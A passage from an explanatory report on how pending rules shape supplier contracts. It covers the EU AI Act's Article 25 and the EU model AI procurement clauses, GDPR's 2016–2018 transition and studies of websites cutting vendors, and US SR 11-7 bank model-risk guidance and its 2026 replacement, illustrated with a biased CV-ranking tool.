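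The Act does require one written agreement, under Article 25, between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it. It does not require one between the bank and its supplier. If the CV tool runs on another company's model, those two companies must set out in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get so that it can comply. Free, publicly available open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The duty starts at the same time as the other high-risk duties, and in July 2026 the European Union made breaches of it punishable by fines.

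That agreement matters to the bank, even though the bank doesn't sign it, because its supplier can't pass on test results that the supplier has no right to obtain. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. For instance, the tool might reach the bank through a reseller. The Society for Computers & Law expects that such an intermediary won't want to promise more than the provider has promised.

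The model clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a calendar year, or after any substantial modification. The supplier must let the auditor interview its staff and enter its premises. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time unless the audit finds a breach. The buyer may also publish the conclusions, which might concern a supplier with other customers more than the breach itself.

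An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider brings a claim. The supplier's indemnity in the model clauses covers claims, including those from regulators, over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". It is unclear whether that would include a discrimination claim by a rejected job applicant, so a bank buying a recruitment tool would want the contract to name such claims.

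A change-in-law clause settles who pays when legal duties change during the contract, but whether a pending rule counts as a change depends on the clause's wording. For example, a supplier with a contract from January 2027 to December 2028 might have to spend €40,000 on meeting the high-risk duties. If the clause covers only laws adopted after signature, the supplier can't pass on the cost, because legislators adopted the Act in 2024. If the clause covers duties that begin to apply after signature, the supplier can pass it on. Another postponement could also count as a change, and the supplier might argue that it no longer has to do the work. That argument is much harder to make when the contract spells out the tests instead of referring to the Act. The model clauses require accuracy and human oversight from the day of delivery, so the July 2026 postponement did not release any supplier that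 had signed them from those duties.

### The EU's model clauses

The model clauses are older than the Act. Jeroen Naves, of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, based them on terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems, three years before the Commission proposed any AI law. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (Naves, April 2023) combined those terms with the high-risk duties in the Commission's proposal, and a revised version followed that September. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so the European Commission, on its pilot page *EU model contractual AI clauses*, invited public bodies to use the clauses voluntarily and to judge case by case whether they were proportionate. A city could therefore have put the high-risk duties into a contract more than four years before they are now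 due to start.

Anyone who put the pending rule into a contract early signed up to wording that was still changing. The April draft required the supplier to ensure that its training data were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no firm with a large collection of CVs could honestly promise. By September Naves had softened this to require that the data be free of errors only as far as possible, and the 2025 version requires only data that are "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. A contract that used the April wording would have stayed stricter than the law until the parties amended it.

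Other terms became firmer. A quality management system and a conformity assessment, in which the supplier checks its own system against the requirements, were optional in September 2023 but became standard in 2025. The term on remaining risk became weaker. The September draft required the supplier's judgement that this risk is acceptable to be reasonable, but the 2025 text omits the word "reasonably", which would have helped a buyer challenge that judgement in court.

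The European Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains the current set, which consists of a full version, a light version for AI that is not high-risk, and a commentary. According to Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, both versions cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight and corrective action, but only the full one requires a quality management system and a conformity assessment and includes detailed audit terms. Neither version is a complete contract. Naves's 2023 drafts left payment, liability and the choice of law to the main agreement. The clauses also have no official force. The Commission calls the 2025 text a working document that does not reflect its official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it.

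Private firms can use the clauses too, and lawyers encourage them to. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends them to any private organisation that buys or sells AI, and the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* matches individual clauses to principles of AI governance for American readers. Wall, a lawyer in private practice, thinks they are fast becoming a reliable source of best practice for private contracts. These recommendations don't show how many firms have signed the clauses. Wall also thinks even the light version is excessive for many uses, such as software that writes marketing copy, and he advises suppliers to work out which terms they can honestly meet. He suggests that a supplier could show adequate quality management by agreeing to keep its certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard in that field.

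### Weaknesses copied from the Act

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, argued in 2023 that a buyer who uses the clauses to pass the Act's duties down to suppliers also passes down its shortcomings. The Act leaves it to later standards to define how accurate or transparent a system must be, and the clauses leave it to annexes that the buyer has to fill in. When the clauses were updated in March 2025, he found in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that almost nothing had changed. The annex on accuracy still contained only an instruction to describe the required levels.

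He expects buyers to fill the gap by citing whatever standards emerge or by letting bidders propose the terms. Either way, the buyer follows rules written by someone else. The few buyers skilled enough to write the annexes themselves would hardly need the model contract, and the others may come to believe that signing it has dealt with the problem. He wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

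His point about standards has held up well, since a buyer still has no European standard to cite on accuracy. Letting bidders write the annex is also risky, because they could set a target that a biased tool meets. The supplier of the CV tool, for example, could offer to shortlist at least half of all suitable applicants, and the biased version would pass because it shortlisted 510 out of 1,000.

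Sanchez-Graells fears that buyers will assume the Commission's model clauses do more than their supporters claim. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* calls them a helpful reference point for public bodies and private companies, and Wall treats them as a library from which to pick terms for particular risks. For a town council that has never bought AI, even an empty annex on accuracy is a reminder to ask about it. Sanchez-Graells accepts that the clauses offer a structured list of things to think about, but he doubts that an inexperienced buyer can turn the list into requirements.

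"Empty shell", his phrase for the 2023 clauses, describes their technical requirements better than their rights to information. A buyer that leaves every annex blank still gets logs, corrective action and a yearly audit. It also gets the technical documentation, which the Act requires providers to write for authorities and testing bodies, not for customers. Under the model clauses, this documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the buyer will use it. A bank using the clauses would therefore have a strong claim to the separate figures for men and women, which the Act requires in the instructions only "when appropriate".

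### One clause beside the duty it copies

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a provider must design a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level in the instructions. The model clause on accuracy repeats this duty almost word for word, but puts the level in the annex, where the buyer can set it, instead of in the instructions.

No court can enforce Article 15 against the supplier of the CV tool before the high-risk duties start, or while the exception for older systems covers the tool. Once the duty applies, a public authority enforces it, and a court would normally hear the case only if the supplier challenged the authority's decision. The judges would then have to decide whether a tool that finds 60% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women is appropriately accurate for recruitment. Article 15 does not itself entitle the bank to compensation,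 although national law might.

With the model clause in its contract, the bank could go to court as soon as the supplier delivered the tool. But if the annex were blank, the bank would face the same argument about what "appropriate" means. The supplier would point to the overall figure of 51% and the bank to the gap between men and women, and each would bring an expert. The bank might win, but neither side could be confident of the result beforehand.

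Suppose the lawyer and the model specialist have filled in the annex. Each year the parties will test the tool on 1,000 new CVs that experienced recruiters have judged suitable, half from men and half from women, and it must shortlist at least 55% of each group. The biased tool fails, while the repaired one passes by shortlisting 59% of the men and 56% of the women. But a tool that shortlists 56% of suitable women in the long run would, by chance, fall below 55% on a sample of 500 women's CVs about three times in ten. The parties should therefore use more CVs or agree on a margin for error. The model clauses already require the supplier to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

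If an audit confirms the failure, the bank writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Depending on the main agreement and national law, a court could then award damages, order the supplier to meet its obligations or let the bank end the contract. The women whom the tool rejected are not parties to the contract, so they usually could not sue under it. They would have to rely on existing discrimination law.

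### Renewal

When the contract nears its end, the purchasing department asks the head of recruitment whether the tool is worth keeping, and the compliance officer can reopen every question from the first round. Test results from real use are available, and the supplier may have redesigned the tool since it signed. The new contract can include any terms the lawyer failed to get the first time.

The bank can insist on this only if it can leave the supplier. The model clauses make leaving easier by requiring the supplier to return the buyer's data in a common file format, hand over the logs and, under an optional term, pass on what the buyer needs to manage the tool's risks alone. A bank that signs a one-year contract now will negotiate the renewal in the autumn of 2027, when the supplier's other customers will probably be asking the same questions.

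## What did GDPR do to suppliers before and after its enforcement date?

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 but did not apply it until 25 May 2018. The European Commission calls this a two-year transition period, which followed eight years of drafting and negotiation. GDPR was pending then, as the AI Act's high-risk duties are now. Researchers can observe part of how firms responded, because anyone who opens a website can detect many of its suppliers.

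GDPR regulates the use of personal data, such as names, CVs, IP addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. In the recruitment example, the bank is the controller of its applicants' CVs. If the supplier stores and scores them on its own servers, it is the bank's processor. If it went beyond the bank's instructions, for example by using the CVs to build a product for other employers, it would count as a controller for that use and could face sanctions.

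Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and requires a written contract with each. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for the bank and its supplier. Article 28 also applied to older contracts that ran past the deadline, although Spain gave businesses extra time to update theirs, as the trade body GPA noted in *Only just over a third of US organisations are GDPR-compliant* (2018). The AI Act is much more lenient towards systems already on sale.

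Earlier national laws capped fines at between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. GDPR raised the cap to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €80 million. Authorities can also fine processors directly. Controllers and processors therefore both had reasons to settle in writing who was responsible for what.

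### Contracts changed early

Microsoft (2017) announced on 15 February that, from March, its cloud licences would include a binding commitment to comply with GDPR when enforcement began. In April, 13 months before that date, Microsoft guaranteed in *Earning your trust with contractual commitments to the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that customers would be able to correct or delete personal data on request, detect and report breaches, and demonstrate their own compliance. Microsoft said that no other global cloud provider had yet publicly offered such terms.

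Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also promised in advance that all its services would comply with GDPR on 25 May 2018. It added its data processing terms to its standard online conditions so they would apply automatically to every customer from that day. It also reported finishing an audit of its services two months before the deadline. In October 2019, it edited a sentence of that report to clarify that its services "can be used in compliance with GDPR". This is a modest claim, since customers can also use them in ways that break the law.

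A supplier with many customers saves a lot by using the same terms for all of them, but the customers then have little say. According to Digital Watch's *European Broadcasters call for more consistent interpretation and enforcement of GDPR*, the European Broadcasting Union complained that large technology companies dictate these contracts to their customers. An early contract could also leave the supplier in control. In July 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, found that the institutions' licence still let Microsoft define and change how it processed their data. By then the Dutch government had already negotiated changes with Microsoft.

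The UK government set GDPR terms for its own suppliers before enforcement began. *Changes to Data Protection Legislation & General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), a notice issued that December, required central departments to start updating their contracts at once. They had to find every contract involving personal data that would still be running on 25 May 2018, write to the suppliers, check that each could comply, and amend the contracts by that date. The notice supplied standard clauses that allowed a supplier to process data only as the contract listed. The supplier also had to report any data loss immediately, and return or delete the data when the contract ended if the department asked.

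The notice also advised departments not to routinely accept price rises for compliance work, on the grounds that any firm doing business in the EU would have to bear this expense. It advised them not to agree to cover a supplier's GDPR fines, because that would defeat the purpose of making suppliers liable.

The work took time even with a template. On 10 April 2018, about six weeks before the deadline, Crown Commercial Service, which arranges shared contracts for public bodies, told suppliers in *General Data Protection Regulations* that it was still sorting its agreements into high, medium and low risk. It would change the high-risk ones first.

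Private buyers made similar demands in online advertising, where a single website may pass visitors' data to dozens of companies. Before the deadline, the trade publication AdExchanger reported in *Expect A Contraction Of The Supply Chain In The Leadup To GDPR* that publishers were renegotiating contracts and trying to work with fewer partners. A privacy officer at Evidon, a firm that tracks such companies, described publishers calling suppliers to demand that they cover any fines. An executive at the advertising company Adform said an advertiser with 25 partners would need 25 compliance checks a year. Both worked for companies with products to sell, but their accounts fit the incentives the law created.

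### How far the work had got

These examples are dated and first-hand, but they come from two of the world's largest suppliers and a national government. Surveys suggest that many ordinary firms were late. ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, found before the deadline that a third of its European respondents thought their organisations might not comply fully until late 2018. Another 17% expected full compliance in 2019 or later.

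*Just 35 Percent of Responding Organizations Are GDPR-compliant* (2018) reports a poll by Deloitte, a consulting firm that advises on compliance. Deloitte questioned more than 490 people working on GDPR during a webcast on 22 June 2018, four weeks after enforcement began. Of these, 34.5% said their organisations could defensibly demonstrate compliance, and another 11.7% planned to "wait and see" how regulators would enforce the law.

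On suppliers, 56% of respondents said their organisations were still working out what data third parties held or what GDPR meant for managing those contracts, and 10.2% had not begun. Only 13.6% were confident that they knew what data third parties had. This figure is probably too low, because choosing that answer also meant saying they used AI and other technology to manage the contracts. A firm that knew what its suppliers held but tracked it in a spreadsheet had no obvious answer to choose. The audience had also signed up for a session on practical steps to compliance, which would attract people who still had work to do.

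Even so, the poll suggests that the number of contracts signed may not show how many organisations complied. An organisation can sign a contract with every supplier without knowing which data they hold, but it can't then give the accurate description of the processing that Article 28 requires.

Firms also predicted their own readiness poorly. *Enterprises fall behind on GDPR compliance* (2019), by the consulting firm Capgemini, reports that 78% of companies had expected in 2018 to be prepared by the deadline, but only 28% had achieved compliance more than a year after it. Capgemini concludes that companies vastly overestimated their readiness, though some may instead have discovered how much the law required only once they started. Suppliers' statements that they will be ready by a future date deserve some skepticism, as do consultants' estimates of how many firms need help.

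### Websites waited for the deadline

AdExchanger's forecast that the supply chain would shrink before May 2018 can be checked against records of the vendors that websites used. A typical site relies on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, videos and fonts. When someone opens the page, the browser contacts the vendors' servers and often passes on an identifier. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites and record each vendor that the browser contacted. They connected through France so that sites would treat them as EU visitors. The software did not click on anything, so it recorded the contacts that sites made without waiting for consent.

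They scanned the sites on 23 and 24 May 2018, just before the deadline, and 13 more times by early December. In the first scan the average site used 14.5 vendors, and one used 199. A week after the deadline the average was 12.4, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of that fall had happened by the second scan, on 25 to 28 May.

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The equivalent figure for Facebook among social media services was 87.2%. The big companies still lost customers, but proportionally fewer than their rivals did. Facebook's presence fell from 49.8% to 45.0% of sites.

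Johnson and colleagues measured the effect on competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If customers leave the smaller two and the shares become 60%, 25% and 15%, the index rises to 4,450. If all three lose the same proportion of customers, the index stays the same. In the week after GDPR's enforcement date, the index for website vendors rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. These values are low because the study treated all kinds of vendor as one market and counted Google's products separately.

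The table gives the changes by type of vendor, measured against the scan just before the deadline.

| Type of vendor | Average per site before | Use after 1 week | Use after 27 weeks | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
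| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% | +4.9% | +56.5% |

The websites made these choices, not the vendors or the visitors. Some advertising companies had announced that they were leaving the EU, but the largest vendor to disappear from the data had been on only 78 sites. Concentration also rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a consent tool, so visitors' unwillingness to approve unfamiliar companies can't explain it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or better compliance. Sites that can't inspect their vendors might also prefer those with large legal departments.

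Sites with only a few EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all in the EU. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the fine is based on worldwide turnover. Such a fine threatens both kinds of site equally, but a site with few EU visitors earns little from them and so loses little by dropping vendors for those visitors.

### Whether the change began earlier

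Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline, so they could not tell from their own data whether websites had already been cutting vendors for months. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) used a public archive of visits to home pages to follow 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 snapshots before the deadline and 12 after. Use of outside services rose throughout the year before the deadline and dropped immediately after it. Websites did not make significant changes when the EU adopted GDPR in April 2016.

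The archive has a gap between 1 May and 1 June 2018, and Johnson and colleagues began collecting data on 23 May, so both could have missed a wave of cuts in the first three weeks of May. To check, they used data from WhoTracks.me, which records tracking companies through volunteers' browsers. Across 1,322 of their sites, the average number of vendors rose by 0.04% from March to April and fell by 0.67% in May, a month that includes the first week after the deadline. A large cut in early May would have lowered the average much more.

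So the contraction that AdExchanger had forecast came only at the deadline. Publishers may well have been renegotiating before then, as the article reported, but they kept the vendors' code on their pages until the last week.

It makes sense that companies amended contracts earlier than they removed vendors from their websites. Both parties must agree to a contract amendment, so a department with hundreds of suppliers needs months to amend all its contracts, and signing early costs little more than signing late. Removing a vendor from a web page is quick, but doing it early reduces advertising income. Research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that advertising prices fall by half without cookie identifiers. A site that dropped its advertising vendors in January 2018 would have lost income for almost five months with no legal benefit.

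Peukert and colleagues found smaller changes than Johnson and colleagues did. EU websites with EU audiences contacted 7.6% fewer outside domains, and Google's market share rose by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in the other study. One probable reason is that the archive's computers were in California, so some sites may have shown them the version meant for Americans. When Johnson and colleagues tested for this kind of difference in August 2018, sites used an average of 1.37 more vendors for a visitor from the US than for one from France.

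The archive showed a drop of 2.2% among websites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, to which GDPR does not apply. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some companies found it cheaper to run one version of a site than two, or expected similar laws at home. The test with American visitors suggests that any spillover had faded within three months.

Neither study had a clean comparison group, because almost any website might have reacted to GDPR. The evidence that GDPR caused the changes is mainly their timing, though Peukert and colleagues also found no significant change at piracy sites, which have little reason to follow privacy law. Both studies cover only home pages, and they can't show what vendors did with the data they received or whether they passed it on. They also can't detect changes to contracts, so a website that had spent 2017 improving its contracts with every vendor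 would look the same as one that had done nothing.

### What lasted

By the final scan in early December 2018, the average site in the study by Johnson and colleagues was using as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. But in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, vendor use was still 6.3% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. If vendor use had kept growing at its earlier rate of about 6% a year, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by then, so a small part of the overall effect may also have lasted.

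By December, websites had restored only 32% of the 91,004 vendor links they cut in the first week. The rest of the recovery came mostly from links to vendors those sites had not used before. A small vendor that lost a customer in May usually did not get it back that year, even though the totals recovered.

Johnson and colleagues attribute about 1.4% of the rebound to the spread of consent tools and perhaps a fifth to the industry's normal growth. They suspect that weak enforcement explains some of the rest, though they could not measure what websites expected regulators to do. Websites had reason to expect little enforcement, because regulators published critical reports on the industry's practices but issued no fines in it until the end of 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30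 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Fines were also rare at first outside web technology. *Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR*, a later survey by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, found that 2% of respondents whose organisations had to comply reported a fine.

Two later events fit this explanation. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its consent standard, and in spring 2021 the French authority set a deadline for enforcing its cookie rules. Around both dates, websites again cut vendors and concentration rose again. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), has the same main results for 2018.

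In the archive data, the number of outside domains that websites contacted soon returned to its earlier upward trend, but the number that set cookies stayed lower in all three groups of sites to which GDPR applies. Vendors that disclosed collecting personal data also lost about 6% of their requests relative to the others. Websites seem to have cut back where the legal risk was greatest. In September and October 2018, Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked many cookies, which probably explains part of the later decline in cookies.

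The changes to contracts outlasted the cut in vendors. In December 2022 the UK Government's *Updated Guidance on Data Protection Legislation* (2022) reissued the standard clauses to reflect Britain's exit from the EU. AWS later extended its data processing terms to all customers, whichever law applies to them. Companies have little reason to change their standard terms back once they have rewritten them, whereas a website that drops an advertising vendor has a continuing reason to replace it.

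Peukert and colleagues cite three other studies of GDPR's effects. Jia and colleagues found that it reduced European firms' ability to attract investment, Janssen and colleagues found that fewer new mobile apps appeared, and Bessen and colleagues found that AI start-ups moved some of their limited resources into compliance. These effects add to the pressure on small suppliers that the website studies found.

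### Why AI is harder to measure

GDPR's two-year transition is the closest precedent for the AI Act's, and the website studies are unusually good evidence because the researchers needed nobody's permission. France's regulator audits popular sites in much the same way. No comparable method exists for the CV-ranking tool. An outsider might learn from the bank's careers page that it uses such a tool, but not how many suitable women the tool ranks too low. Measuring that would require access to the tool and a set of CVs whose quality somebody had already judged. Researchers can send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but the replies depend on the recruiters as well as the software.

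Even for websites, the number of vendors is only a rough stand-in for privacy. A site that replaced five small advertising companies with Google would have fewer vendors, but it would be sending data about the same visits to a company that already knows far more about the visitors. The equivalent count for AI might be the number of banks that have stopped using a particular tool, which would not show whether the replacement ranks people any better.

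The website studies also tracked whether buyers dropped suppliers, so they would miss a supplier's improvements to its own product, such as deleting data after a week instead of a year. For AI, product improvements matter most, and they usually take longer than removing a line of code. A supplier may need months to collect better data, retrain a model and test it again, so one that waits until the last week, as the websites did, will probably miss the deadline or withdraw the product.

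The rebound would be the hardest part to detect. In 2018, researchers repeated the same scan every few weeks, so they could see the vendors return. If the CV tool's supplier removed its penalty for career breaks just before December 2027 and restored it the following summer, the bank would find out only if it ran the same test both times.

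## What did non-binding bank guidance do to model suppliers?

For fifteen years, US regulators expected banks to run repeated tests of that kind on the models they bought, though no law listed the tests. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these expectations in April 2011 in supervisory guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and all three agencies withdrew it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance carried no fines and no start date for duties, so any pressure on suppliers had to build up without a deadline.

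### What the regulators expected of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text of SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. Banks use models to value investments and to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. The inputs may rest partly on judgement, but the output has to be quantitative. A tool that scores CVs probably fits this definition, while one that drafts rejection letters probably doesn't. This distinction became important once banks started buying chatbots.

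The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by people who didn't build it and gain nothing from its approval. These reviewers need the skill to find flaws and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

Most of this work takes place in model validation, which has three parts. Validators check whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the bank's purpose. They monitor the model in use, because customers and markets change, and track how often staff overrule it. If staff do so often, or their corrections regularly improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. Finally, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened.

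Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year. If the prediction is right and borrowers default independently, between about 173 and 227 will default in 95 years out of 100. If 260 default, the validators have to find out why. The supplier may reply that there was a recession, when defaults aren't independent and the range should be wider. The validators then have to decide whether the model failed or the year was unusual.

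The regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year. A bank was not supposed to use a model with significant faults, except under tight limits until the faults were fixed.

All this also applied to models that banks bought. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require from suppliers evidence of how they developed the product, test results showing that it works, and a clear statement of its limitations. The regulators also expected suppliers to keep monitoring the product's performance and report it to their customers. They told banks to test the model against their own results and to plan for the supplier ending support.

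When suppliers keep their code secret, as many do, the regulators told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the output with another model's). Both methods would work on the CV-ranking tool. For example, the bank could take 500 CVs, add a one-year career break to a copy of each, and have the tool score both sets. If the copies score lower, the tool penalises career breaks, and the bank can raise that specific fault with the supplier without having seen the code.

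### How examiners gave the guidance force

SR 11-7 set no binding requirements, so examiners could not penalise a bank for breaking it, but they used it to judge how well a bank controlled its models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the text, says the guidance was intended for supervisors as well as banks, and that every bank should make its policies consistent with "supervisory expectations".

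The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (October 2025), a checklist for examiners, shows what this meant in practice. For a bought model, the examiner considers whether the bank has the supplier's development evidence and test results, a list of the model's limitations, and its own assessment that the model suits the bank. The examiner also checks for common ways of cheating, asking whether a model that failed validation is still in use, whether anyone toned down a finding so that a model could pass, and what reason management gives for leaving any model off the bank's inventory.

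The answers can affect the bank's CAMELS rating, a confidential score that covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor score can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and delay a merger. The examiner's legal basis came from binding standards that require banks to have adequate internal controls and audits, while SR 11-7 described what adequate controls over models looked like. The FDIC also told examiners not to criticise a bank with a few simple models just because it lacked some items on the list.

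A large bank therefore faced a high probability of being checked every year, whether or not a legislature kept to its schedule, because examiners came back regularly and could ask for the same file each time. If a supplier objected to the bank's questions, the bank could easily answer that its examiner would ask them too.

### What reached the suppliers

Bank staff turned the regulators' guidance into task lists. GARP (2015), a paper from an association of risk professionals, broke the passage on suppliers into numbered validation steps, including regular checks on supplier-provided data and sensitivity tests where the code is closed. Banks could easily turn such steps into a supplier questionnaire.

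Suppliers' replies were often incomplete. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* lists what its staff commonly lack when they validate bought models for clients: a chance to interview the developer, access to the code, adequate documentation, the supplier's development data, and an explanation of the custom settings. RiskSpan sells validation, so it has a reason to make the job sound hard. But regulators had told banks to require these items, and a firm that validated many bought models still found them missing often enough to list them. Banks evidently bought the models anyway and tested them without the missing information.

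Some suppliers told banks that the guidance didn't apply to them. In *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* (2025), the cybersecurity company Proofpoint tells its bank customers that it understands what SR 11-7 requires of them, but that its products fall outside the guidance because it does not build financial models. Proofpoint probably published this standing reply because banks kept asking.

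The reasoning is weak because the regulators' definition covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, not only financial ones. Software that uses statistics to estimate how likely an email is to be fraudulent could meet it. In any case, the bank had to decide whether the software met the definition and defend that decision to the examiner. Still, a supplier's page saying that the definition doesn't apply is convenient for a busy purchasing department to keep on file.

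This evidence shows that banks made requests and that some suppliers gave them little. It does not show how often a supplier fixed a model because a bank's validators had found a fault, since neither side has much reason to publish that.

### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies jointly issued the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is 12 pages long, down from 21. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser on almost every point that mattered to suppliers.

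| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models covered | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; generative AI, agentic AI and simple rule-based software are outside |
| The risk in question | Any adverse consequences, including financial loss, bad decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
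| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and data |
| Supplier's evidence | Banks should require it | Banks should understand the supplier's model |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could hold it against the bank | "will not result in supervisory criticism" |

The agencies excluded generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but expected banks to apply suitable controls of their own. Other machine-learning models, such as those used for credit scoring, remain covered.

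In the section on suppliers, the agencies acknowledge that a bank "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology" that it would have for its own models. They add that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable" and that validating bought products is still important. They say sound practice includes understanding how the supplier designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs, and then monitoring whether it stays accurate.

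A bank can hardly understand those things without asking the supplier, so the new text still implies that the bank should ask. But the agencies dropped the sentence telling banks to require evidence, along with the expectation that suppliers monitor their own products and report the results. A validator who used to forward that sentence to a reluctant supplier now has to justify the request by the bank's own needs.

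Regulators promised not to criticise banks for non-compliance with the guidance, but they warn in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The FDIC wrote in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism; the other two agencies left out that word. Under either wording, an examiner can still object when a bad model endangers the bank. Objecting to a missing test report is much harder when the model has not yet caused trouble, and banks had been asking suppliers for that kind of early evidence.

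The change surprised the industry. *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that one of the largest industry groups had lobbied to remove SR 11-7, while model risk managers wanted to keep it. One manager described "mass confusion" in which nobody knew what to do. Much of the managers' influence inside their banks probably came from the backing of examiners, which would explain why they wanted to keep SR 11-7. With the guidance gone, a head of lending who wants a new product next month has less reason to wait for the managers' approval.

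### How a buyer can define the rule away

Banks had found a way around SR 11-7 before the regulators withdrew it. In April 2026, Risk.net asked 13 banks how they treated large language models. According to the summary on its *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated them by default. The other eleven, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided case by case according to the risk. *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, the full article, describes risk managers asking when a model does not count as one.

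According to a later Risk.net comment, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks responded by classing Microsoft's Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, like word processors, which put them outside the guidance. Staff could then start using them without validators first having to explain how they work. Many people in the industry defended this choice because they saw validation as an obstacle and thought their banks couldn't risk falling behind.

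The wording of the 2011 definition gave the banks a fair case, because it required quantitative output and a meeting summary is not an estimate. But the banks applied the label to the product as a whole, although the definition depended on what the product did. If a loan officer asks the same assistant to rate an applicant's credit risk from one to ten, the output is a quantitative estimate and the assistant is arguably working as a model. Risk.net lists both writing emails and assessing credit risk among the tasks for which banks use generative AI. The regulators had also said in a footnote that methods outside the definition should still go through a rigorous control process, so the label should have exempted banks from validation but not from all other checks.

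A more serious argument is over whether validation is possible at all. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model. Nobody outside the developer can assess its design properly, and it may answer the same question differently each time, so there is no fixed prediction to compare with an outcome. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk manager at Citi, accepts much of this, but in a March 2026 paper he proposed that banks classify both the underlying system and the applications built on it as models, and validate them before use. He regards a human check on the output as the most important control, and wants staff to work from a library of approved prompts. He based his proposals on tests whose results he could not publish because they were confidential, so other banks can't judge how well the proposals worked.

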